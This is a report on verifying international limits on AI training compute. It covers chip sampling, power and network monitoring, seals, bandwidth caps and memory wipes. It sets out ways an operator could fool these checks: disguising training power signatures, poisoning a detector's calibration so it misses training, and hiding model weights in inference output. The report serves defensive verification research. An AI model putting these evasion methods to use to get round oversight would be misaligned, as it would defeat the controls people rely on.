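Baker and colleagues suggest checking AI data centers for hidden rooms of undeclared chips with the method nuclear inspectors have long used to look for hidden rooms and pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreements require a state to hand over a preliminary design as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Inspectors then visit and photograph the construction site. Later they walk through with detailed building plans, looking for anything the drawings leave out, and they may check the equipment's maximum capacity.

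*Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) describes the IAEA's inspections at Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel. Inspectors could not check every relevant feature, so they checked the most important ones completely and sampled the rest. The biggest challenge was ensuring that nobody changed a feature after they had checked it. Inspectors traced and documented critical pipes, and they re-checked randomly chosen cells just before workers closed them permanently.

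In a data center, the equivalent moment is just before builders close the walls, floors and ceilings, while cables and pipes are still visible. After that, a data center is easier to check than Rokkasho, because no radiation keeps people out and an inspector can lift a floor panel years later. But operators refit halls whenever new chips arrive, so a verified plan may go out of date within a few years.

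Laser scanning helps inspectors detect changes at a site. *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* (Jung, Lebrun and colleagues) describes a scanner that records a scene to millimeter accuracy in a few minutes. Software compares the new scan with an old one and marks whatever has moved, even if the scans were taken from different positions. Inspectors have used the method since 2014 at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent nuclear fuel, according to *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025). They make a precise scan of each new tunnel section after excavation, then use quicker mobile scanners to look for later changes.

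This would transfer to data centers with little change. A general inspector could learn to operate the scanner, while an engineer would decide whether a new pipe matters.

Jung and colleagues report that ground-penetrating radar can reach 15 meters into dry sand or concrete but sometimes less than one meter into wet clay. Their infrared camera can distinguish temperatures 0.1 degrees apart and reveal pipes or walls behind a surface, but a warm wall is weak evidence in a building full of hot computers.

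Existing data centers are harder to verify because nobody inspected them during construction. A verifier would have to rely on new scans, drawings filed with local authorities and perhaps the builders' invoices.

Rokkasho also shows the problem with setting verification requirements late. Japan shared its early designs, but the IAEA could not yet say exactly what it needed, and the operator's contracts made changes difficult. Data centers still being designed could have separate meters, camera mounts and sealable racks at little extra cost if someone specifies them before construction begins.

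### How many chips to check

Scanning the label on every server would take ten people about eight days. Opening every server, at 45 minutes each, would take two technicians more than four years, so inspectors need to open only a sample.

Let p be the share of chips that are missing or swapped. A randomly chosen chip is in order with probability 1 − p, so n randomly chosen chips are all in order with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% sure of finding at least one bad chip, the inspectors need that probability to be 5% or less:

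(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share missing or swapped | Chips at the example site | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9%, enough for the secret run | 7,900 | 37 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

For small shares, the number of checks needed is close to 3/p. It hardly depends on the size of the site. Because inspectors never check the same chip twice, they need slightly fewer checks than the formula gives, about 2,950 in the last row.

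For a FLOP cap, 299 checks are probably plenty, because a thousand missing chips would need nearly eight years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A cap on the number of chips held might require the larger sample, since every missing chip would count against the limit.

An operator gains little by taking a small share of the chips from each of many sites. If it removed 790 chips from each of ten such sites, 37 checks at one site would have a 25% chance of finding a bad chip, but 37 checks at every site would bring the chance back to 95%. The verifier has to pool the results, because one wrong serial number at one site looks like a clerical error.

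The formula assumes that the sample is random and that every check is reliable. Both assumptions can fail.

For the sample to be random, the operator must not know or influence which chips the inspectors will choose. It should submit its final chip list before the draw and move no equipment until the checks are over. For the draw, each side can seal a secret number in an envelope. They then open both envelopes and use the sum to seed a random-number program that selects the chips, so neither side controls the outcome.

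The 299 checks should each cover a different server. A smuggler is likely to take whole servers, so if one chip is present, the other seven in its server probably are too, and checking them adds little. Inspectors also need to check some randomly chosen rack positions against the registry, because a sample drawn from the operator's list cannot include undeclared chips.

If a check detects a swapped chip only half the time, the effective share of swapped chips falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the sample has to grow to 598 chips. If a fake always passes the check, even checking all 100,000 chips would not find it.

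Honest mistakes can cause false alarms. If 0.5% of the records are wrong because of typing errors or recent repairs, a sample of 2,995 will turn up about 15 mismatches even if nobody is cheating. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, that a technical mismatch does not show whether the cause was malice or malfunction. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree beforehand on how an investigation escalates. At a data center, the first stage could be to seal the server and give the operator a day to produce the repair record.

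### What opening a server reveals

The IAEA sorts falsified items by how much of the declared material is missing. A gross defect is an item such as an empty container in place of a full one. A partial defect still contains some of the declared material, and a bias defect is missing only a little. A dummy server is a gross defect, a server with four chips instead of eight is a partial defect, and a server with one slightly slower chip is close to a bias defect. All of these servers can have correct labels on the outside.

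Inspectors can check what a server contains in several ways without relying on its label. The quickest is to read the chips' stored serial numbers through the server's management software, but the operator controls that software. Removing the cover exposes dummy chips and empty slots. This work needs a data-center technician, particularly if the server is liquid-cooled and its hoses have to be disconnected. The operator may prefer to have its own staff handle the hardware while the inspectors watch, which also avoids disputes over who caused any damage.

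In a more thorough check, called a bench test, the technician disconnects the server from the network and connects it to the inspectors' test computer. Each chip then has to complete a calculation in the time that its declared model should need, and no other machine can do the calculation for it. A dummy chip cannot do this, and an older chip will probably be too slow.

Inspecting 59 randomly chosen servers gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of the servers in the data center. The operator will want to choose when each one goes offline, since removing a server during a large training run can interrupt it. Inspectors can seal the chosen servers immediately after selecting them and open them a few hours later, once their work has moved to spares.

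Neither the inspector nor the engineer can detect a well-made alteration inside the chip. Someone may have added a hidden function during manufacturing or changed the part that reports on the chip's activity, without affecting its speed or appearance. A copied identity is also hard to detect. An operator could move a declared chip to a secret site and replace it with an unrecorded chip of the same model, using the old label and, if the operator has extracted the key, the old digital identity. Cankaya would treat any processor that the relying side did not make itself as permanently untrusted, even after inspection. A laboratory can examine a few chips more deeply, as discussed in the section on chips' own reports.

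### Comparing electricity with the declared chips

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 1% metering error on the site's 140 megawatts equals the power used by 1,000 chips. Good billing meters are accurate to about 0.2%, so the power used by 200 chips could still go undetected.

The larger problem is that the 1.4-kilowatt figure applies to a chip under heavy load. If an idle chip draws 0.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, then a meter reading of 129 megawatts instead of 140 could mean either that about 7,900 chips are missing or that about 11,000 are idle.

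Workloads change as demand for inference rises and falls with users' waking hours and as training runs stop for repairs. Hot weather also increases the power used for cooling. If cooling takes 20 megawatts, a 10% increase on a hot day looks like 1,400 extra chips. A site that mixes several generations of chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers, needs a separate estimate for each type, and each estimate adds error.

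The same uncertainty can hide undeclared chips in the building. An operator could report that all 100,000 declared chips are under heavy load, but leave 11,000 of them idle and use the 11 megawatts saved to run 7,900 undeclared chips. Total power draw would still be 140 megawatts.

A verifier can reduce the uncertainty by asking for an hourly record of the workload, although the operator writes that record. It can also ask for a full-load test, in which every declared chip runs an agreed program for an hour, so that the operator can't blame a low reading on idle chips. Inspectors should walk through the halls during the test, because an operator could run electric heaters to hide missing chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, each test would cost the operator about $200,000 in lost computing, which is affordable once or twice a year.

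All of this depends on metering every source of power. An electrical engineer has to trace the grid connections, generators, gas turbines and batteries, because a single unmetered supply invalidates the total. The engineer also has to confirm that each meter is on the correct cable.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) concludes that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, similarly treats outside measurements of power draw, heat and network traffic as clues. It proposes some combination of cameras, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors in the building for reasonable assurance.

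Serial numbers seem to be a better check on missing chips than power meters. Reading 299 of them is about as sensitive as a perfect 1% power check, and the workload does not affect the result. Meters are more useful between visits, when they can reveal a large new undeclared load. Power sensors on single racks or chips, which the next section covers, could make power checks better at detecting missing chips.

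### Checking the cables

The cabling shows which chips could train a model together. A network engineer follows the cables from each sampled server to the switch at the other end and checks them against the operator's network map. A thick bundle of fiber that runs through a wall to a place not shown on the floor plan is a strong sign of undeclared machines. Finding no such bundle is weaker evidence that there are none, because a hidden hall could have its own separate network.

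Cabling would matter much more under a proposal that Scher and Thiergart consider promising. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that a model reads and writes but not the much larger volume of data that groups exchange when they train together. A verifier could enforce this arrangement on existing chips without seeing any code. A general inspector could count the cables leaving each group, but a network engineer would have to confirm the speed of each connection. The next section covers network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data itself.

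### Seals, cameras and gates

A count starts to go out of date when the inspectors leave. Seals and cameras keep it useful for longer by showing whether anyone has touched the equipment since. A seal is a numbered tag or wire that should be impossible to remove without leaving a mark. The inspector records the number, photographs the seal and compares it with the photograph on the next visit. Nuclear facilities have more than 23,000 such seals, according to the draft treaty's commentary.

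Seals are less suited to servers than to stored nuclear fuel, because servers break down and have to be opened for repair. If a tenth of the 12,500 servers need opening each year, legitimate repairs will break 1,250 seals, about 24 a week. The verifier could keep someone on call to replace the seals, or require technicians to make each repair in front of a camera and keep the old seal. Seals work best on things that nobody should need to open, such as floor hatches, unused doors and blocked cable ducts.

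Cameras must cover the fronts and backs of the racks. If one camera can watch ten racks from one side, the site needs about 625 cameras, plus more for doors and loading docks. Data centers already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors are more likely to install their own. The IAEA's cameras sit in sealed enclosures that show signs of tampering, have backup batteries and send regular reports on whether they are working. Cameras also need reliable light at all hours, which could be a nuisance for operators who keep their halls dark.

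Cankaya recommends using cameras, sensors or vetted guards to continuously monitor who enters and which devices they touch, along with random inspections of the seals. The paper does not rely on seals alone, because a capable state can build a replica of the system and practice attacking it in secret.

Inspectors can also monitor a data center's gate. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Scher and Thiergart estimate that jointly monitored gates could be in place at data centers within two years.

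Chips are easier to smuggle out than missiles, but not in large numbers. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 7,900 chips in their servers weigh almost 130 tonnes. A chip removed from its server, still on its circuit board, weighs only a few kilograms, and an employee could carry several in a backpack. Guards would have to search bags as well as trucks, and someone would have to match every shipment sent out for repair with a return.

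Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. They therefore argue that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with site visits as a backstop. This would save labor. However, the data show how past treaties divided the work, not how often each method would have detected cheating, and inspectors cannot distinguish a real server from a good dummy through a camera.

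The draft treaty would instead use continuous on-site verification. Its commentary cites a precedent for permanent inspectors in private businesses, which is that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present.

### Coming back unannounced

Randomly timed visits make it much riskier for an operator to borrow chips for the day or, as alleged in the Supermicro indictment, set up dummies. If an operator removes chips for three months of the year and the verifier picks four visit dates at random, the chance that at least one falls within those months is 1 − 0.75^4, or 68%. With 12 visits it is 97%. Inspectors still need to check a large enough sample on each visit to notice the missing chips.

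Inspectors need visas, transport and an escort, so an "unannounced" visit to a foreign country usually comes with some warning. A few hours' warning is probably acceptable, since nobody can reinstall a thousand servers in that time, but a few days' warning might not be. Stationing inspectors in the country permanently is one way to shorten it.

Arms control offers several models for on-site inspection. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that countries do not use this right when the suspect is backed by a great power. They propose that unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Power readings vary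 widely even at compliant sites, so the trigger would have to be set with considerable care.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade-law firm, describes an American program that approves particular foreign data centers to receive controlled chips. To be approved, some operators may already have to allow on-site compliance reviews.

### Which steps need an engineer

General inspectors can count racks, scan labels, check seals and compare rooms with a drawing. Electrical and data-center engineers are needed to explain readings or take machines apart. The assignments below are estimates.

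| Task | Design the method | Vet the equipment | Carry it out | Judge an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count racks and read serial numbers | Technical professional | Technical professional | General inspector | Technical professional |
| Open and test servers | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional | Rare specialist, if a chip may be altered |
| Compare electricity use | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional |
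| Check cabling | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional |
| Place and check seals and cameras | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | General inspector | Rare specialist, if someone may have forged a seal |
| Verify the building's design | Technical professional | Technical professional | General inspector with an engineer | Technical professional |

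Most of these engineers come from large labor markets, so a verifier could hire them. Few people can design a seal that a state cannot forge, or recognize when a state has forged one. These specialists can do most of that work in a laboratory and do not need to join every visit.

### Keeping the operator's secrets

Operators have good reasons to dislike these visits. An inspector could infer something about how a company trains its models from the network layout, and something about its plans from the number of chips in each hall. The inspector might also copy data with a modified scanner or leave a device behind. Harack and colleagues write that the openness needed to show compliance may make a state less secure. They consider this tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

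The usual compromise in arms control is managed access, which lets the operator hide anything the inspectors do not need to see to answer their question. In a data center, inspectors would leave their phones outside, and staff could escort them along agreed routes. Staff could also turn off screens, cover customers' names and remove storage drives before opening a server.

Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no unauthorized training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. The kind of visit described here can keep those details secret, but it cannot rule out unauthorized training, because a rack looks the same whether it is training a model or running one.

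Documents need protection as well. Johnson and Ehinger recommend keeping highly sensitive design information at the plant, in a controlled area under both IAEA and state seals, so that neither side can open it secretly. They also note that inspectors can often verify a sensitive feature indirectly, by watching a test or checking the equipment around it. For example, an engineer could check a cooling system with a secret design by measuring the heat it removes, without seeing inside it.

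To ease the operator's suspicion about the equipment, the verifier could bring ten identical barcode scanners and let the operator pick one for the inspection and another to take apart. This would not catch a flaw that only an expert could recognize, but a barcode scanner is simple enough for the method to work reasonably well. Cankaya adds that an operator may insist on inspection teams with members from diverse backgrounds, who watch each other.

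Managed access fails if the operator can close off too much. A military hall with 8,000 chips would be enough for the year-long secret run. If inspectors cannot enter the hall, they can still meter its power supply and watch its doors, but they would have to assume that it holds as many chips as its power supply could run and that none of them is doing the declared work.

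## Measuring what chips are doing with power sensors and network taps

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns and send different data over the cables, although inspectors can't tell them apart by looking at a rack. A verifier can measure power draw and network traffic from outside the chips, with its own instruments. Telling them apart matters most when training is halted but inference is still allowed.

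### How training shows in the power supply

During inference, a chip passes data forward through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and an optimizer update, which makes those changes. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the optimizer update is the clearest sign of training. They expect that memory speed limits the chip during the update, briefly lowering its power draw.

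Researchers clamped a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 to measure changes in its current. A changing current creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a voltage in the coil, so the method doesn't require cutting a cable or trusting the server's software. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier trained on labeled examples then sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in those examples.

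Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the power dip raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. These results are encouraging, but a state would have the time and staff to try many more disguises.

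Chips also report their own power use and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used those readings to detect training without a probe. But the operator's software supplies the readings and could fake them, which is the reason to put a sensor outside the chip.

### A detector that knows only the permitted work

A classifier needs examples of forbidden work, and a cheating operator won't supply examples of its best-disguised work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses examples of declared work instead. The operator declares everything its chips will do, the verifier records the pattern of current that work draws, and the detector flags anything else.

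Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 with a clip-on coil. The permitted work was inference with a small language model of 168 million parameters, plus sitting idle. The detector works as follows:

1. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows, a new one starting every second, and calculates 25 features of each, such as how the signal's strength is spread over different frequencies.
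2. An algorithm called an isolation forest learns from windows of permitted work and gives each new window a score for strangeness. It splits the data at random again and again, and a strange window ends up alone after only a few splits.
3. A second recording of permitted work sets the threshold. Kimpson put it at the level that 5% of those windows exceed.
4. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

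The detector flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among permitted inference. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The margin was thin, however. The threshold was 0.629 and the best-disguised run never scored below 0.658, but a different pair of calibration recordings could plausibly have raised the threshold to as high as 0.641. Kimpson also did not test disguises that adapt to the detector, or the disguise that had given Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

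Kimpson also tried two classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, which came from the same model of GPU. The classifier trained on examples of disguised training labeled every window of prompt-reading as training. The other, trained without those examples, completely missed the best-disguised run. A verifier therefore probably can't buy a finished detector and use it at every site. Someone would have to make new recordings at each site, and again whenever the operator changed its models or software.

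### Why a bad recording can fail silently

If the recordings leave out some permitted activity altogether, the mistake is easy to notice. When Kimpson left out idle time, the detector signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

If the calibration recording includes training, the detector can miss training later. Kimpson's recording had 340 windows, about 28 minutes of work. When 18 windows (90 seconds) of training were added, they became the most unusual 5% of the recording, which raised the threshold to the level of training. The detector then caught none of the best-disguised run. Permitted work fell even further below the threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms, just as it would at a site that followed the rules.

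An innocent mistake can have the same effect. In another test, the calibration recording included idle time, but the detector had not been trained on any. It gave idle windows very high anomaly scores, which raised the threshold, and it missed all 188 hidden episodes.

A verifier can test for this by running known training and checking whether the detector flags it. This test would have exposed the idle-time mistake, because the faulty detector flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. It would not have exposed the 90 seconds of training, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The test needs training that closely resembles permitted work, and preparing it takes a specialist.

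Kimpson recommends recording under conditions in which the operator cannot train a model. Somebody therefore has to know what the chips are running without relying on the sensor, but supervising a few chips for a few days is far easier than supervising 100,000 for a year. The recordings need to span several days, because a detector that learned from a single session flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days.

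### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is 2.7 a day for each chip. At that rate, sensors on every chip at the example site would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day.

A single alarm is a very weak basis for an estimate. If false alarms occur at random, the true average for such a period could plausibly be from 0.025 to 5.6 alarms. The one alarm also came while the chip was idle. Kimpson monitored only 0.475 hours of permitted inference on the test day, with no alarms, which is too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour.

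| Basis for the estimate | False alarms per chip-hour | False alarms per day at 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm in 8.8 hours, at face value | 0.11 | 270,000 |
| 95% range around that one alarm | 0.003 to 0.63 | 7,000 to 1.5 million |
| 95% upper bound for inference alone | 6.3 | 15 million |

At five minutes per alarm, 270,000 alarms would keep about 2,800 people busy for an eight-hour shift. The range of 7,000 to 1.5 million alarms would require between 73 and almost 16,000 people, which is too wide a range to plan staffing.

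Staff would also need to be able to read job records, so they can check whether an alarm has an innocent explanation. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, and the score doesn't show what. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs, so a technician's diagnostic software might well set it off. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but proves nothing by itself.

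Most of these alarms would not need a person to check them, though. A training run that matters would occupy thousands of chips at once. Kimpson's detector was in alarm for at most about 0.1% of idle time, so around 100 chips at the example site would be in alarm at any moment. The 7,900-chip secret run would add thousands more. A verifier could ignore single alarms and investigate only when the number rises well above normal. This works if false alarms on different chips are independent, but some won't be, because a software update could change the current every chip draws on the same afternoon.

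Better estimates of the false-alarm rate would take little testing. Suppose the verifier wants ten people to handle every alarm individually, at five minutes each. They could handle 960 a day, or one per chip every 2,500 hours. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms are no more frequent than that, the verifier would have to run the detector for about 7,500 chip-hours of varied, permitted work without a false alarm. A hundred chips could do that in just over three days.

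Installing sensors on every chip would take a lot of work, because someone would have to open all 12,500 servers. As with inspections, a random sample of 37 chips would probably catch the 7,900-chip run. But an operator that knew which chips had sensors would train on the others, so the verifier would have to hide its choice. It could perhaps fit identical sealed boxes to every server and leave most of them empty, which would reduce the number of sensors needed but not the labor.

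Operators may object to the recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and parameters of neural networks. The recordings are also large. Kimpson's equipment produced about 400 kilobytes a second, which would come to 40 gigabytes a second for 100,000 chips. A small computer beside each sensor could calculate the scores and delete the recording, but both sides would have to vet that computer too.

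### One meter for a whole hall

A large training run also produces a regular cycle in power draw that a much slower meter can detect. About once a second, all the chips calculate, then exchange results and wait for each other, so the whole hall's power draw rises and falls. Inference has no shared cycle, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

The beat drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or their connections get congested. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) therefore borrowed a method from sonar, the Viterbi algorithm, to find the most likely path of a drifting tone through noise. In their simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings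 a second, and an electrician could clamp it onto an existing supply cable.

They then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method caught at least 87% of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, hiding the rhythm increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. If that held at full scale, the secret run would need between 15,000 and 29,000 chips instead of 7,900.

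A daily false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about one false alarm per meter every three years, which is far easier to staff than 270,000 a day. But these results come from simulated power data, and in every simulation the suspicious run used 90% of the computing power behind the meter. The 7,900-chip run would be only 8% of the example site, so smaller permitted jobs could easily hide its rhythm. Separate meters for each hall or row of racks would help. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also trigger the method, so an engineer would have to rule that out.

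Power data could also let a verifier estimate the maximum amount of hidden computation without identifying what it is. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), the same three researchers derive an upper bound on the hidden work consistent with a power reading. Kimpson reports that the bound becomes much tighter once the verifier can re-run the declared work.

### Taps at the edge of the building

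Intercepting a data center's internet traffic from outside reveals little about training. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, the distinctive traffic stays on the internal network. A verifier would have to tap the network cables where they leave the building, or between the racks.

A network tap at the edge can't capture the training itself, but it makes the results of secret training hard to use, because the operator has to send instructions in and get the finished model or its answers out. If the verifier has a fingerprint of everything that crosses the edge, it can later ask the operator to account for any part of it.

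The fingerprint is a hash, a short number calculated from the data. Changing a single letter changes the hash completely, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier keeps only the hashes. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secured computer, which checks it partly by re-running the declared work.

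In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note from April 2026, Cankaya estimates that the equipment for edge taps would cost less than 0.01% of what the data center costs. It costs so little because text takes up very little space. A group of 256 GPUs serving a chatbot produces about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. At 250 bytes each, mostly packaging, that is 96 megabytes a second. A site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya allowed for a hundred times that much traffic and estimated the equipment at $885,000, for a site that cost about $9.3 billion.

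These figures leave out guards and cameras, which could easily cost more than the taps. An untapped cable would defeat the system. Cankaya therefore proposes that the verifier continuously monitor the taps' cabling and the site's perimeter, and install sensors to detect suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers.

A tap can also miss messages hidden inside permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that removes many of the hiding places. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that the operator could otherwise choose freely, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information.

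The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers, because re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs could hide up to 40 megabits of data a second in those differences. At that worst-case rate, the site could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and some developers already run their models that way.

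### How both sides can trust a tap

Neither side would trust a tap the other supplied, and building a chip that both trust would take years, if it is possible at all. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by using optical splitters.

A splitter is a piece of joined glass fiber that sends a fixed share of the light, for example 10%, down a second fiber. It has no electronics or software, so an engineer can inspect it. The operator puts one on the cable that carries hashes to the verifier and receives a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can then calculate the same hashes from its own data. If they match, the transmission contained nothing but the hashes. The operator also controls when the hashes are sent, so the tap can't use their timing to send a message.

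The gateway also needs random numbers for overwriting packets, and neither side may choose them. The two sides' devices therefore combine secret numbers, as in the draw that selects chips for inspection. Hashes can leak information if the data is easy to guess, because the verifier could hash a likely message and look for a match. To prevent this, Cankaya proposes cutting the traffic into blocks whose contents are too hard to guess.

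Similar devices already work among people who distrust each other. The German stock exchange uses dozens of taps with reprogrammable chips to record trades, and German authorities have approved a network card of this type for secret NATO data. Cankaya expects the parts for a tap to cost less than $10,000.

### Taps between racks

Taps inside the building can detect training directly, because they can capture the updates that racks send each other. But they have to handle far more data, too much to store in full. Cankaya calculates that the connections leaving a group of 256 GPUs can carry about 205 terabits a second, more than 200,000 times the group's chatbot traffic.

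Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fiber and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fiber at a time to the recording equipment. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would be enough to catch some updates, and the operator couldn't predict which ones. A captured update is so detailed that practically no other calculation could have produced it. These taps would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data center, depending on which connections they cover. The low end is about $25,000 for a group of GPUs that costs $12 million.

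Splitters would work on existing cables only if enough light still reaches the receiver. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the signal, and Cankaya expects even this small loss to cause measurably more connection failures across a large site. Single-mode fiber, which data centers use for longer distances, usually carries enough light to allow for the loss, but the cheaper multimode fiber inside many GPU groups usually doesn't. Replacing the multimode transceivers, the parts that turn electrical signals into light, would cost about 1% as much as the data center.

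Splitters do not work on copper cables. Monitoring copper requires either a tap that reads the electrical signal and sends it on, which adds delay, or a monitoring port that the switch maker builds into its chips. Cankaya expects either approach to be expensive and to need at least a year before manufacturing can start. The problem is growing because Nvidia already connects 72 chips by copper in a single rack and plans racks with many more. Google's chips come in groups of more than 9,000, connected by optical links that are hard to split, so a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without its traffic passing through a tap.

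The supply of optical switches is another constraint, since manufacturers made roughly 10,000 of them in 2023. With one switch for every 256 GPUs, the world's current GPU stock, equal to about 15 million H100s, would need almost 59,000 switches, and the 100 million expected by 2027 would need about 390,000. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with edge taps, then adding taps on the connections to data storage, which would show when an operator loads or saves a model.

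### Making training too slow

A verifier could limit the traffic between racks instead of watching it. Scher and Thiergart propose such a limit for groups of chips. At the example site, Cankaya's figure of 96 megabytes a second for 256 GPUs equals 12 megabytes a second per rack, nearly all of it packaging. A limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack would therefore still allow text inference if the packaging were trimmed slightly.

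Training needs much more bandwidth because it ordinarily sends an update at every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, sending a full update at 10 megabytes a second would take nearly 28 hours. A rack's normal connections could send it in about a second.

A verifier could easily enforce such a limit physically, rather than rely on a software setting, by routing traffic through hardware as slow as the 100-megabit network cards of the 1990s, which carry at most 12.5 megabytes a second. The limit would inconvenience some permitted work, such as image generation, which in Cankaya's tests produced about 300 times as much output per GPU-hour as text generation.

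The most serious objection is that developers are learning to train with much less communication. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed its updates 146-fold and exchanged them only once every 30 steps. The same compression would reduce an update for a trillion-parameter model, at four bytes per parameter, to 27 gigabytes, which would take 46 minutes to send at the limit. If 30 steps of calculation take five minutes, training would be about ten times slower, and the example site would need around ten months instead of 29 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

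A tenfold delay is useful but much less than a ban. The actual delay may be longer, because Covenant-72B used only about 20 groups of chips, the example site has 3,125 racks, and nobody has shown that the technique works as well with thousands of groups. But the technique will probably improve, so the verifier would need a specialist in large-scale training to decide when to lower the limit.

### Wiping the memory

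Low-communication training depends on each rack keeping its own progress between exchanges. Regularly erasing the rack's memory would destroy that progress. With the limit in place, a rack needs at least 28 hours to send out a full, uncompressed update, so wiping its memory daily could badly damage a secret run.

The verifier also needs proof that the memory was wiped. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an engineering company's test of one way to get it. The verifier sends a starting number, from which the computer calculates enough further numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. Recalculating a missing number takes at least 65,536 steps in the main memory, and the tested processor could do only about 41,000 in that time. A computer that answers correctly in time must therefore have stored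 the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

Amodo Design first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. It then measured the method's speed on a server with H200s. From those measurements, it estimated that wiping one tray of a much larger Nvidia GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding disks. A daily wipe would take up 3% of the tray's working time. Including disks raised the estimate to more than 24 hours, because the test disk started at its advertised speed but slowed to an average of 160 megabytes a second. At that rate, wiping 15 terabytes takes about a day.

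These are estimates, and Amodo Design corrected its first published ones because they left out part of the security requirement. The company has not wiped a full rack. All the devices in a rack would have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move data between them. Network switches also have memory, and the company has not yet worked out how to wipe it. Keeping disks outside the racks might solve the speed problem, but it would require redesigning the data center.

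### What a network technician could do

Nobody has piloted any of these methods at a working AI data center. The current sensors have worked on single GPUs in a laboratory, and the slow power meter has worked only in simulation. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software at 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge carries 100,000. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time.

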